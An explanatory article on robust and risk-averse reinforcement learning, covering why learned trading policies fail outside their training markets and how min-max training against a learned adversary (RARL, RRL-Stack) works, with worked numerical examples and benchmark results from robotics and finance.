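# Training trading policies against a learned adversary: robust and risk-averse reinforcement learning for financial markets

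## What the two agents do and why learned trading policies break

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have applied it to many trading decisions, such as when to buy or sell a stock, how to execute a large order, and what prices a market maker should post (a market maker continuously quotes prices to buy and to sell and earns the difference). The resulting programs often do well on the market data they were trained on but badly on later data. Adversarial training, one attempt to fix this, trains a second program alongside the trader and rewards it for making the trader do badly.

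### A trader that decides once a second

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) uses an agent simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. Once a second, the agent places a buy order, places a sell order, or does nothing. It observes only how many shares it holds and how far buy orders outweigh sell orders in the market, or the reverse. These two quantities are its state. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state.

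After each second, the agent receives a reward equal to the change in its portfolio's value since the previous second. Every share is valued at the current market price, a practice traders call marking to market. If the agent holds 100 shares and the price rises from $50.00 to $50.03, the reward is $3, even if nobody would have bought 100 shares at $50.03.

The return is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, the discounted sum of these rewards over an episode, such as one trading session. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. In finance, "return" usually means the gain on an investment, so Gao and colleagues call that gain profit and keep "return" for the discounted sum.

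To find a good policy, the agent can keep a Q-table. It has one cell for each pair of state and action, and the number in the cell estimates the return that follows if the agent takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles, give the standard rule for updating a cell:

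$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just seen. Suppose the cell for "buy" holds 5.00, the agent buys and receives 2.00, the best cell in the next state holds 4.00, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new estimate is 2.00 + 0.9 × 4.00 = 5.60, so the TD error is 0.60, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the cell to 5.06. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but occasionally takes a random one, because it can't improve its estimate for an action it never tries. When the state has too many variables for a table, designers use a neural network to produce the estimates, or the policy itself, which is called deep reinforcement learning.

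Nothing in that rule penalises variability, and traders care about variability. Gao and colleagues therefore judge their agents by the Sharpe ratio, which is mean profit divided by its standard deviation. A policy that earns $10 a day on average with a standard deviation of $20 scores 0.5; one that earns $6 with a standard deviation of $6 scores 1. (An unusually good day also widens the deviation and can lower the score, which is a known oddity of the measure.)

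### Why the policy fails outside its training market

Rewards in markets are mostly noise. Over one second, a stock's price moves for many reasons, which rarely include the agent's own decision. If a purchase earned $3, a single TD error doesn't show whether the choice was good or lucky. Averaging over many visits to the same state helps, but slowly. The learning methods are also sensitive to their settings and starting values, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something went wrong, as Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

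Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, trained a neural-network policy five times on daily prices of 21 US stocks from 2023 and 2024, changing only the random seed. In the first half of 2025, when tariff news shook the market, the five copies averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.010, with a standard deviation between copies of 0.618. The average loss was about 5%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. With a spread this wide, the result from any single copy would have depended heavily on its seed.

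More practice would help, but a trading agent loses money when it experiments with random orders, whereas a simulated robot that falls over can simply start again. Hoque and colleagues note that financial institutions hesitate to allow much of this experimentation. The agent therefore learns from historical records, which are finite and often make a strategy look better than it is. They may leave out companies that went bankrupt, or include figures that nobody knew at the time.

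A simulator built on such records must also determine how the market would have responded to the agent's orders. Market replay repeats the recorded orders unchanged, so the simulated market does not substantially respond to the strategy under test, as Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues point out in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019). Their alternative fills the market with artificial background traders who do respond, but it is unclear whether that market resembles a real one. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) adds that what an agent can learn in such a market is limited by how well the background traders imitate real orders. Gao and colleagues used replay of a single stock, so their once-a-second trader trained in a market that could not respond to its orders.

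Errors in the treatment of trading costs do similar damage. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), several surveys found that many learned strategies stop being profitable once tests include realistic transaction costs. A better learning algorithm does not help much. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) argues that refinements of Q-learning do not remove the bias when the simulator models order execution poorly.

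Even a perfect simulator of last year's market would not account for later changes in that market. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, reduced the states and rewards in their data to one dimension each and plotted them, which showed that the test period had shifted away from the training period. They attribute such shifts to changes in interest rates, inflation and the behaviour of market participants. Yang's experiment shows how much the period matters. With its parameters locked, the same policy design improved to an average Sharpe ratio of 0.809 in the calmer second half of 2025, but a fund that simply held the US stock index scored 1.756 over the same months.

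Finally, other traders react. Hoque and colleagues describe an arms race in which a strategy earns less as more people adopt it. The agent's own orders also matter. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026), a market maker's executions move the short-run price, which changes the value of the shares it already holds. An agent that has traded only in a replay has encountered neither effect.

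The review by Hoque and colleagues contains conflicting evidence about how general the failure is. One chart shows reinforcement learning holding up in rising, falling and volatile markets, but the chapter on challenges describes strategies that worked in one period and failed later. The failures probably deserve more weight than the chart, because part of the review's evidence comes from synthetic data.

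*Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) offers a good counter-example on a narrow task. An order has to fill within a set time, and the agent decides when to wait in the queue and when to pay the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) to trade at once. Tran and Yu trained policies on 954 Nasdaq stocks in 2019, then ran them unchanged on thousands of unseen stocks in 2020–21 and 2025–26. The cost came within 0.015 spreads per share of what a policy achieved when its training had included the stock. Tran and Yu call that comparison weak, since one stock among some two thousand barely influences a policy trained on all of them together. They put more weight on the finding that a policy trained on the stock's own history did no better. But none of their designs carried over to a spread regime that training had not covered.

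One plausible reason for the better outcome is that the task does not require the agent to predict prices. Another is that the agent rescales its observations by the stock's last thirty minutes of trading, which removes some of the difference between markets from the policy's input.

### A second agent

In several of these problems, the next price depends on a factor that the trader does not control, and the training market contains too little of it. Adversarial training lets a second learning agent control that factor.

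The mathematical setting is a Markov game, a decision process in which the next state and the rewards depend on the actions of several agents. A Q-table now needs a cell for each state and each pair of actions. The game is zero-sum if one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose that each second the trader buys or sells one share while an opponent pushes the price a cent up or a cent down. The trader gains a cent by buying before a rise or selling before a fall and otherwise loses one, and the opponent receives the opposite amount. If the trader always buys, the opponent should always push down, and then the trader should switch to selling, and so on. The chase stops only when both choose at random with equal odds. Neither can then do better by changing alone, and that is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, writing $J^1$ for the trader's expected return and $\pi^1_*,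 \pi^2_*$ for the equilibrium strategies,

$$J^1(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*) \ge J^1(\pi^1, \pi^2_*) \quad \text{for every other strategy } \pi^1,$$

and the same condition holds for the opponent with the roles exchanged.

Zero-sum games have a convenient property, which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use to justify their method. At equilibrium the trader's return equals the highest return it can guarantee against the worst opponent:

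$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} R(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} R(\mu,\nu),$$

where $\mu$ is the trader's policy and $\nu$ the opponent's. Hence the name min-max training.

The remedy is to train two agents in one market. The protagonist, which will trade alone after training, learns to earn a high return with low variance. The adversary learns to lower that return and make it more variable. Depending on the design, it might push prices, raise volatility, or take over some of the protagonist's actions. As the adversary improves, the protagonist trains in harder markets than those in the historical data. In the version by Gao and colleagues, each agent also sees the other's immediate reward, which is a strong assumption for opponents.

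### From control theory to trading

The idea is older than deep learning. Control engineers had long worried that a controller designed on a model would fail on the real machine, so they developed H-infinity control, which treats errors in the model as outside disturbances. If the model predicts that a pendulum will swing ten degrees and it swings twelve, engineers can assume that the model is correct and that something gave the pendulum an extra push. A controller that withstands every push up to some strength will then also withstand every modelling error of matching size.

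Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper with a 2005 journal version. An "actor" learns the best control while a "disturber" learns the most harmful push, and both learn from the same TD error. The disturber is penalized for the square of each push, and if the penalty is too small, the problem has no usable solution. In a single demonstration on a toy problem, they trained a controller to swing up a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested it at 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller succeeded and a standard controller failed. In the original conditions, however, the standard controller needed fewer swings, so the robust one gave up some performance there.

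Pinto and colleagues applied the scheme to neural networks and simulated walking robots, with an adversary that pushes the robot's feet or torso. Their method, RARL, alternates between training the two agents. They argued that nobody can list every way the real world might differ from a simulator, and that a learned adversary finds the damaging cases without a list. Pan and colleagues added the concern with variance in 2019. In finance, Spooner and Savani (2020) gave an adversary control of the market model in which a market maker trains, and Gašperov and Kostanjčar (2021) let an adversary displace the market maker's quotes. Gao and colleagues applied the variance-seeking adversary to stock trading in 2021. In 2026, Xia and colleagues used an adversary that perturbs macroeconomic indicators, from which a generative model then produces artificial price histories.

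### Five grades of test

A policy that withstands the adversary may still fail in the market. Training against an adversary that controls volatility prepares the protagonist for changes in volatility, but perhaps for nothing else. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) also distinguishes robust reinforcement learning, which concerns the worst case, from research on generalisation, which concerns average performance in new environments. Both matter to someone about to trade next year's market.

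So it matters a great deal what a test changed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) offers convenient numbers. Its adversary can set the rate of arriving orders anywhere from 300 to 500 and volatility anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0. For a protagonist trained against it, the possible tests fall into five grades:

1. The adversary met in training. The protagonist faces the same opponent again.
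2. New settings inside the range that the adversary could create. The paper's fixed market, with an arrival rate of 400 and a volatility of 1.1, sits exactly in the middle of both ranges.
3. Settings outside that range, for instance a volatility of 3.
4. A different kind of change, such as higher fees or a crowd of traders who order at random.
5. A later historical period, with real prices from after the training data.

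Each grade applies to a particular agent on a particular test. The same paper has another market maker that never trained against the adversary, so for that agent the adversary's market is a test against a new opponent. Some tests are hard to grade. Morimoto and Doya's disturber pushed the pendulum during training, and the test changed the pendulum's weight and friction. This looks like grade 4, but a control theorist would argue that making the pendulum heavier is equivalent to pushing it.

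The grades are also not in order of difficulty. Tran and Yu had no adversary, but their tests can be graded against the range of their training data instead. Their policies did well on stocks from six years later (grade 5) and failed in spread regimes outside that range (grade 3). A later period may or may not resemble the training period, so a good result on one later period is weak evidence about the next. Yang's two halves of 2025 both count as grade 5, but the average Sharpe ratio was about zero in one and 0.8 in the other.

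## The min-max training loop

In RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, a protagonist with policy $\mu$ and an adversary with policy $\nu$ act in the same simulator. At each step, both observe the same state $s_t$. The protagonist draws an action $a^1_t$ from $\mu$, the adversary draws $a^2_t$ from $\nu$, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward $r_t$ from both actions. The protagonist receives $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$.

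The objective, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, write in nearly the same form, is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu \in N}\; R(\mu,\nu), \qquad R(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of adversary policies the designer allows. For a simulated robot, the designer fixes $N$ by deciding where the adversary may push and how hard. The inner minimum finds the adversary in $N$ that is most damaging to a given protagonist. The outer maximum then picks the protagonist that does best against its most damaging adversary.

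Pinto and colleagues came to this objective by a detour. A policy with a good average over many versions of the simulator's physics could still fail in many of them. So they turned to conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst versions only, say the worst tenth. An earlier method, EPOpt, finds those versions by varying friction and mass. RARL has the adversary look for them instead, and the limit on its force does the job of the percentile. At zero force the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, the protagonist trains on worse and worse cases, until the adversary is so strong that the task becomes impossible. (This is an analogy. They don't derive which percentile a given force corresponds to.)

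### One round of training

Both policies start with random parameters. A round then runs as follows:

1. Run both current policies in the simulator for a batch of episodes, and record the states, both actions and both rewards.
2. Keep only the states, the protagonist's actions and the protagonist's rewards. Pass them to an ordinary learning algorithm, which adjusts $\mu$ towards higher returns. The adversary's parameters stay frozen.
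3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times, with fresh episodes each time.
4. Freeze the protagonist and do the same for the adversary, using its own actions and the negated rewards.

After the last round, the designer keeps $\mu$ and throws the adversary away.

Freezing one agent's policy makes each half of the round a normal single-agent problem. While the adversary's policy stays fixed, for example, the protagonist can treat its pushes as part of the physics. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy. Each agent had a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 100 rounds on the easiest task and 500 on the others.

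Later versions change the details. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates the adversary before the protagonist and keeps a separate store of past experience for each. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) describes two common schedules. In the first, both are updated equally often. In the second, the adversary is updated several times for each update of the protagonist (three times in the paper's experiments), which should bring it closer to the inner minimum before the protagonist responds.

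### How a push can stand in for a wrong model

The idea that RARL takes from H-infinity control, treating a model's errors as outside pushes, fits in one line. If the simulator computes the next state as $\hat f(s,a)$ and the real system follows $f(s,a)$, the error is

$$w(s,a) = f(s,a) - \hat f(s,a).$$

An adversary that adds exactly $w$ at every step puts the protagonist in the real system, without anyone knowing what the real system is.

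A trolley might weigh 1 kg in the simulator and 2 kg in reality. When the motor pushes with 10 newtons, the simulated trolley accelerates at 10 m/s² and the real one at 5 m/s². An adversary that pushes back with 5 newtons brings the simulated acceleration down to 5 m/s² as well. If the designer caps the adversary at 3 newtons, the simulated acceleration cannot fall below 7 m/s², so at that motor force the adversary can mimic a mass of at most about 1.4 kg.

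Pinto and colleagues also treat the added friction of a rougher floor as extra forces at the points of contact that oppose the motion. Li and colleagues extend the idea to sensor noise and outside disturbances.

In the trolley example, the push that imitates the heavier trolley is always half the motor's force, so it depends on what the protagonist does. A RARL adversary sees only the state. It can learn to anticipate the action if the protagonist always acts the same way in a given state, but it can't match the error exactly if the protagonist acts partly at random. Robust Markov decision processes, the starting point for *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), avoid this problem because the adversary chooses the probabilities of the next state after seeing both the state and the action.

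The other limit is which parts of the system the adversary can disturb. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) used an adversary that could only add to the robot's own motor commands, by at most a quarter of the robot's range. They think such an adversary probably can't imitate large changes in mass and friction.

### What random noise misses

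Many failures need a particular sequence of pushes, so random pushes, though much simpler than a second learning agent, rarely trigger them. If a robot falls only after ten pushes in a row to the left, and each random push is equally likely to go left or right, any given run of ten pushes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of toppling it. A learning adversary also starts out pushing at random, but each fall earns it a reward, so it pushes left more often, and after enough training it may topple the robot in most episodes. Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining, which trains an image classifier mainly on the pictures it gets wrong.

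The most damaging push also depends on the state. One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart stood still and the pole already leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. The more natural-looking push, against the direction of travel, does less harm because the cart can just slow down. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the adversary pushed horizontally while the robot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, which reduces the foot's grip.

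A comparison on a simulated driving task supports the argument. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues tested drivers under a trained adversary and under random interference, which added one random action for every ten of the driver's own. The adversary lowered the reward more, and in one run it steered an ordinary driver into a wall. Drivers trained with random interference were also less robust than those trained with an adversary.

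The adversary has to keep learning, because a protagonist that always faces the same disturbances can memorise how to respond to them. But damaging disturbances don't always help the protagonist learn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted the states of a two-legged robot during RARL training and found that it was often slumped and nearly motionless, in positions where it could learn little more about running.

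### A floor under the return

Let $V$ be the value of the objective, and suppose that the policy $\mu^*$ attains it. Then for every adversary $\nu$ in $N$,

$$R(\mu^*,\nu) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu' \in N} R(\mu^*,\nu') \;=\; V.$$

The inequality holds because no member of a set can lie below the set's minimum, and the equality holds by the definition of $\mu^*$. The protagonist is therefore guaranteed a return of at least $V$ against any member of $N$.

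The floor does not depend on the opponent being hostile. If $N$ contains the policy of never pushing, the floor also holds in undisturbed conditions. The floor established in the simulator carries over to the real system if a policy in $N$ could have produced the modelling error $w$ and the rewards still follow the same rule.

$V$ is an expected return, so single episodes can fall below it. If the adversary is outside $N$, the first step of the proof fails, and the proof does not establish anything about the return. Vinitsky and colleagues likewise limit the bound to the specified perturbations.

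Adding more to $N$ in response can only lower $V$ or leave it unchanged, because the minimum over a set never rises when the set grows.

### The price of caution

Suppose a trading firm has two policies and considers two market conditions. The numbers are expected returns.

| | Calm | Shock | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive policy | 10 | −8 | −8 |
| Cautious policy | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Min-max training picks the cautious policy, and $V$ is 1. Randomising between the two policies doesn't help, since any chance of playing the aggressive policy lowers the return in a shock. The pair "cautious, shock" is also a Nash equilibrium, because the firm does best with caution if the adversary always causes a shock, and the adversary does best with a shock if the firm is cautious.

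If shocks come 10% of the time, the aggressive policy earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 on average, and the cautious one earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The firm gives up an average of 4.5 per episode to raise its worst case from −8 to 1. With a shock probability of $p$, the averages are $10 - 18p$ and $4 - 3p$, which are equal at $p = 0.4$, so the cautious policy earns less on average when shocks come less than 40% of the time.

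The objective contains no $p$, so it selects the same policy whether shocks come every other day or once in a thousand days. That is reasonable if a loss of 8 could bankrupt the firm or if the 10% estimate is worthless. Otherwise, 4.5 is a lot to give up. The main alternative, domain randomization, draws the conditions for each training episode at random from a range and maximises the average. With shocks in 10% of the episodes, it would choose the aggressive policy.

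If the exchange halts trading, a third condition that the designers left out, the cautious policy earns −12 because it can't adjust a hedge. The floor of 1 still holds for calm and shock, but not for a halt. If the designers had included the halt in $N$, the cautious policy's worst case would have been −12, and min-max training would have preferred the aggressive policy as long as it earned more than −12 in a halt. So which policy counts as robust depends on the conditions the designers list before training starts.

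### What alternating updates deliver

The proof assumes a policy that attains $V$, but RARL has no step that computes one. Pinto and colleagues explain that exact methods repeatedly solve a minimax problem, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) states that the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find for neural networks, and gives this as the reason for training one agent at a time.

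In the firm's game, updating the two players in turn reaches a stable outcome. If the market starts calm, the protagonist becomes aggressive, the adversary switches to shocks, the protagonist becomes cautious, and neither then has a reason to change. In the game of one-cent price moves, the same procedure cycles forever.

It can also get steadily worse. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), by Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, has a neat example. The protagonist picks a number $x$ to maximise, and the adversary picks a number $y$ to minimise,

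$$y^2 - x^2 + \alpha x y.$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$. If each agent in turn plays its best reply to the other, the protagonist sets $x = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}y$ and the adversary sets $y = -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}x$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a start at $y = 1$, the alternating values of $x$ and $y$ are 0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on, shrinking towards zero. With $\alpha = 4$ they are 2, −4, −8, 16 and grow without bound, although the solution is still $x = y = 0$. RARL reduces this effect by taking a limited number of gradient steps per turn instead of playing a full best reply, but Tanabe and colleagues still expect instability because each agent's training conditions keep changing.

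So what comes out of training is some policy $\hat\mu$ with an unknown floor. The usual way to estimate the floor is to freeze $\hat\mu$, train a new adversary $\hat\nu$ against it and measure the return. But

$$R(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu \in N} R(\hat\mu,\nu),$$

so the measured value is never below the true floor, sampling noise aside, and a weak adversary makes the protagonist look better than it is. If the firm's test adversary never discovered how to cause a shock, the aggressive policy would score 10, when its floor is −8. Vinitsky and colleagues make the same point about choosing settings. A high score may mean only that the adversary was weak, and a low one may mean that the agent was.

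### The five robots of 2017

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated machines from a standard collection, with TRPO alone as the baseline. They trained 50 policies for each task and method, each from a different random seed. The scores below are the best policy's total reward with no disturbance, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Task | Where the adversary pushed in training | TRPO alone | RARL |
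|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in thick liquid) | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best run scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on every task, including Swimmer and Hopper, except the pendulum, where the methods tied. This test is grade 2 on the five-grade scale, because the adversary's range includes a push of zero.

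This is odd if robustness reduces performance in calm conditions, since the cautious policy should then do worse there. Perhaps ordinary training had left a lot of room for improvement. Pinto and colleagues mention that only a small fraction of runs on tasks like Walker2d produce a stable walk, and an adversary's pushes may have moved some policies away from poor strategies.

For the test with an adversary, they froze each trained policy and trained a new opponent against it. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the TRPO policies did, though they show this only in graphs. The test is again grade 2 for RARL, because the new opponent used the same forces as the one in training. It is grade 4 for the TRPO policies, which had never experienced a push of any kind, so RARL's advantage was to be expected.

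The most interesting test varied the pole and torso masses, and also varied friction for the three robots with legs. In training, the pole mass was 4.89, and the torso mass was 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d. The TRPO policies lost a lot of reward when friction changed, and the RARL policies lost less. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better in most combinations. These results, too, appear only in graphs. As with Morimoto and Doya's pendulum, the test is grade 2 where the adversary's permitted pushes could have had the same effect as the changes, and grade 4 elsewhere.

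### Later re-runs

Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the test of mass and friction with their motor-command adversary and ten seeds. A single adversary hardly helped on a grid of masses and frictions. Hopper averaged 1,182 after ordinary training and 1,094 after adversarial training, while HalfCheetah went from 5,659 to 5,593 and Ant, a four-legged robot, from 6,336 to 6,349. The adversary helped more on a harder set of tests that changed friction on individual body parts, where Hopper rose from 472 to 913 and Ant from 2,908 to 3,206. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the 2017 results came partly from applying forces to carefully chosen joints. If so, much of the benefit came from the designers' knowledge of where robots are weak.

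Results from the test with a newly trained opponent are harder to compare across papers. In *UACER*, RARL's protagonists averaged 258 on a walking task and 268 on a running task, but only 14 on a hopping task. The 2026 paper by the same group repeats the first two figures alongside 261 and 275 for an ordinary algorithm. But the ordinary algorithm was tested without an adversary, so the similar scores aren't evidence that adversarial training was useless.

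Zouitine and colleagues measured the loss in average performance most clearly. They trained policies for five robots with ten seeds each, then tested them on a grid that varied three masses or frictions at once. They scaled the scores so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm, gets 0 and M2TD3, the method of Tanabe and colleagues, gets 1. RARL scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.30 on average, so it improved the worst case but lowered the average, much as the cautious policy does. On HalfCheetah, the worst case improved from −546 to −212 while the average fell from 2,351 to 207. However, Ant improved on both measures, and results varied widely between seeds.

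Domain randomization scored 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average, better than RARL on both. No policy can have a better worst-case score than the max-min policy on the same set of conditions. If the RARL adversary controlled the same masses and frictions, as the benchmark's design suggests, then either the alternating loop had not found the max-min policy or the worst-case difference was noise, which is possible given the spread between seeds.

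Results from Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the design of the training loop affects worst-case performance. They compared RARL with a version of their own method. Both used DDPG, but theirs updated the policy and the worst-case conditions simultaneously and let the value estimate depend on those conditions. Across four robots with one, two or three uncertain quantities each, their version had the higher average worst-case return in all twelve settings. On Ant with only the torso mass uncertain, that return was 1,280, compared with −1,240 for RARL.

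## Instability, adversary strength and overfitting to one opponent

In the example by Tanabe and colleagues, the two agents diverged because each made a full best reply to the other. Small gradient steps are gentler, but they don't guarantee convergence either. The standard illustration is a game in which the protagonist picks $x$ to maximise, and the adversary picks $y$ to minimise,

$$f(x,y) = xy.$$

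The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both agents take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment, the new values are $x + 0.1y$ and $y - 0.1x$, and the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x+0.1y)^2 + (y-0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

The distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or about 64% in 100 steps, as the pair spirals outwards. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

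RARL updates its agents in turn. If the adversary's update uses the new $x$, the agents circle the solution instead of spiraling away from it. Starting from $x = 1$, $y = 0$, their distance from the solution stays between 0.97 and 1.03, so they neither diverge nor converge.

Extragradient updates fix the problem in this particular game. Both agents take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. With this change, the same 100 steps shrink the distance by 39%. Wu and colleagues list extragradient updates among earlier attempts to improve RARL, along with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the gradients so that training can escape poor solutions.

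### A simple system that the loop can destabilise

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) shows that RARL can be unstable even on linear-quadratic systems, which are about the easiest problems in control theory. In these systems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and the cost is quadratic. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* cites this result as a reason to change the training method.

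A made-up system with a single number as its state shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, and let the next distance be $x + u + w$, where the protagonist chooses $u = -kx$ and the adversary chooses $w = lx$. Each step costs the protagonist $x^2 + u^2$, and the adversary pays $3w^2$ for its push, much as Morimoto and Doya's disturber paid for the square of each push. Every step multiplies $x$ by $1 - k + l$, so the total from a start at $x = 1$ is a geometric series:

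$$J(k,l) = \frac{1 + k^2 - 3l^2}{1-(1-k+l)^2}, \qquad |1-k+l| < 1.$$

Without an adversary, the best controller is $k = 0.618$, with a total cost of 1.62. As an adversary raises $l$ toward 0.618 against this controller, the denominator goes to zero while the numerator stays near 0.24, so the total cost grows without limit. The adversary's best reply is therefore to push so hard that the state never returns to the target, even though every push is penalized.

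Yet the game has a perfectly good solution at $k = 0.82$ and $l = 0.27$, with a total of 1.82. Against that controller, holding the state away from the target costs the adversary more than it gains. The trouble is the starting point. An adversary can destabilise any controller with $k$ below about 0.71, and the controller that ordinary training produces falls below that line. (The robust controller costs 1.73 in calm conditions, about 7% more than the ordinary one.)

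### Letting the protagonist move first

Another remedy has the protagonist anticipate how the adversary will respond. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* argues that this game is the natural description of robust training, because a policy has to be fixed before it is tested in the world. Its method, RRL-Stack, makes the protagonist the leader.

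If $\theta$ stands for the protagonist's parameters, $\psi$ for the adversary's, and $r(\theta)$ for the adversary's best reply, the protagonist follows the total derivative of its return $f$:

$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi}.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second accounts for how a change in the protagonist's policy would change the adversary's reply.

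In Tanabe and colleagues' example with $\alpha = 4$, alternating best replies diverge. The adversary's best reply is $y = -2x$. The protagonist's ordinary gradient is $-2x + 4y$, which depends on the adversary's current $y$. The total derivative is $-10x$ for every $y$, so it always points toward the solution.

The correction takes a lot of computation because it needs second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. It also vanishes in a zero-sum game if the adversary plays its exact best reply, since $\partial f/\partial\psi$ is then zero. It can help when the adversary hasn't yet reached its best reply, or when the game isn't zero-sum.

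RRL-Stack also changes the adversary's reward, so its game isn't zero-sum. The paper argues that a zero-sum adversary has an incentive to make the task impossible. One did this in the paper's motorway simulation, where the protagonist tries to merge from a ramp and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. After around 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter. No policy could merge any more, and the protagonist learned only to drive to the end of the ramp.

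### An adversary that leaves something to learn

In RRL-Stack, the adversary maximises

$$\alpha \times (-\text{protagonist's return}) + (1-\alpha)\times(\text{best achievable return}).$$

A third agent trains in the environment the adversary creates, to estimate the best achievable return. Suppose a blocked lane gives every driver a return of 0, while an aggressive but passable car gives the protagonist 2 and a perfect driver 10. A zero-sum adversary ($\alpha = 1$) blocks the lane, because 0 is less than 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, blocking scores 0 and the passable car scores $-1 + 5 = 4$. The adversary now scores highest by creating situations that the protagonist handles badly but could learn to handle well.

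The tests used five seeds per method and 48 episodes per policy. On the motorway, drivers trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ learned to cross quickly to the far lane. They received clearly higher rewards than drivers from zero-sum or ordinary training when the other car's aggressiveness varied from 0 to 10. This result is grade 2 if the adversary had the same range in training.

In a second task, a lunar lander had to handle a delay between command and action. The adversary could choose a delay of 0 to 10 steps at every moment, and the test held the delay fixed, which is also grade 2. RRL-Stack did best at delays of 0 to 3 steps, and every method did badly beyond 4. Results depended heavily on $\alpha$. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked, but 0 produced fragile landers and even 0.6 made them overcautious. With $\alpha$ held at 0.5, the leader's update also gave steadier training than the two usual alternating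 schedules, so the new reward doesn't account for the whole improvement.

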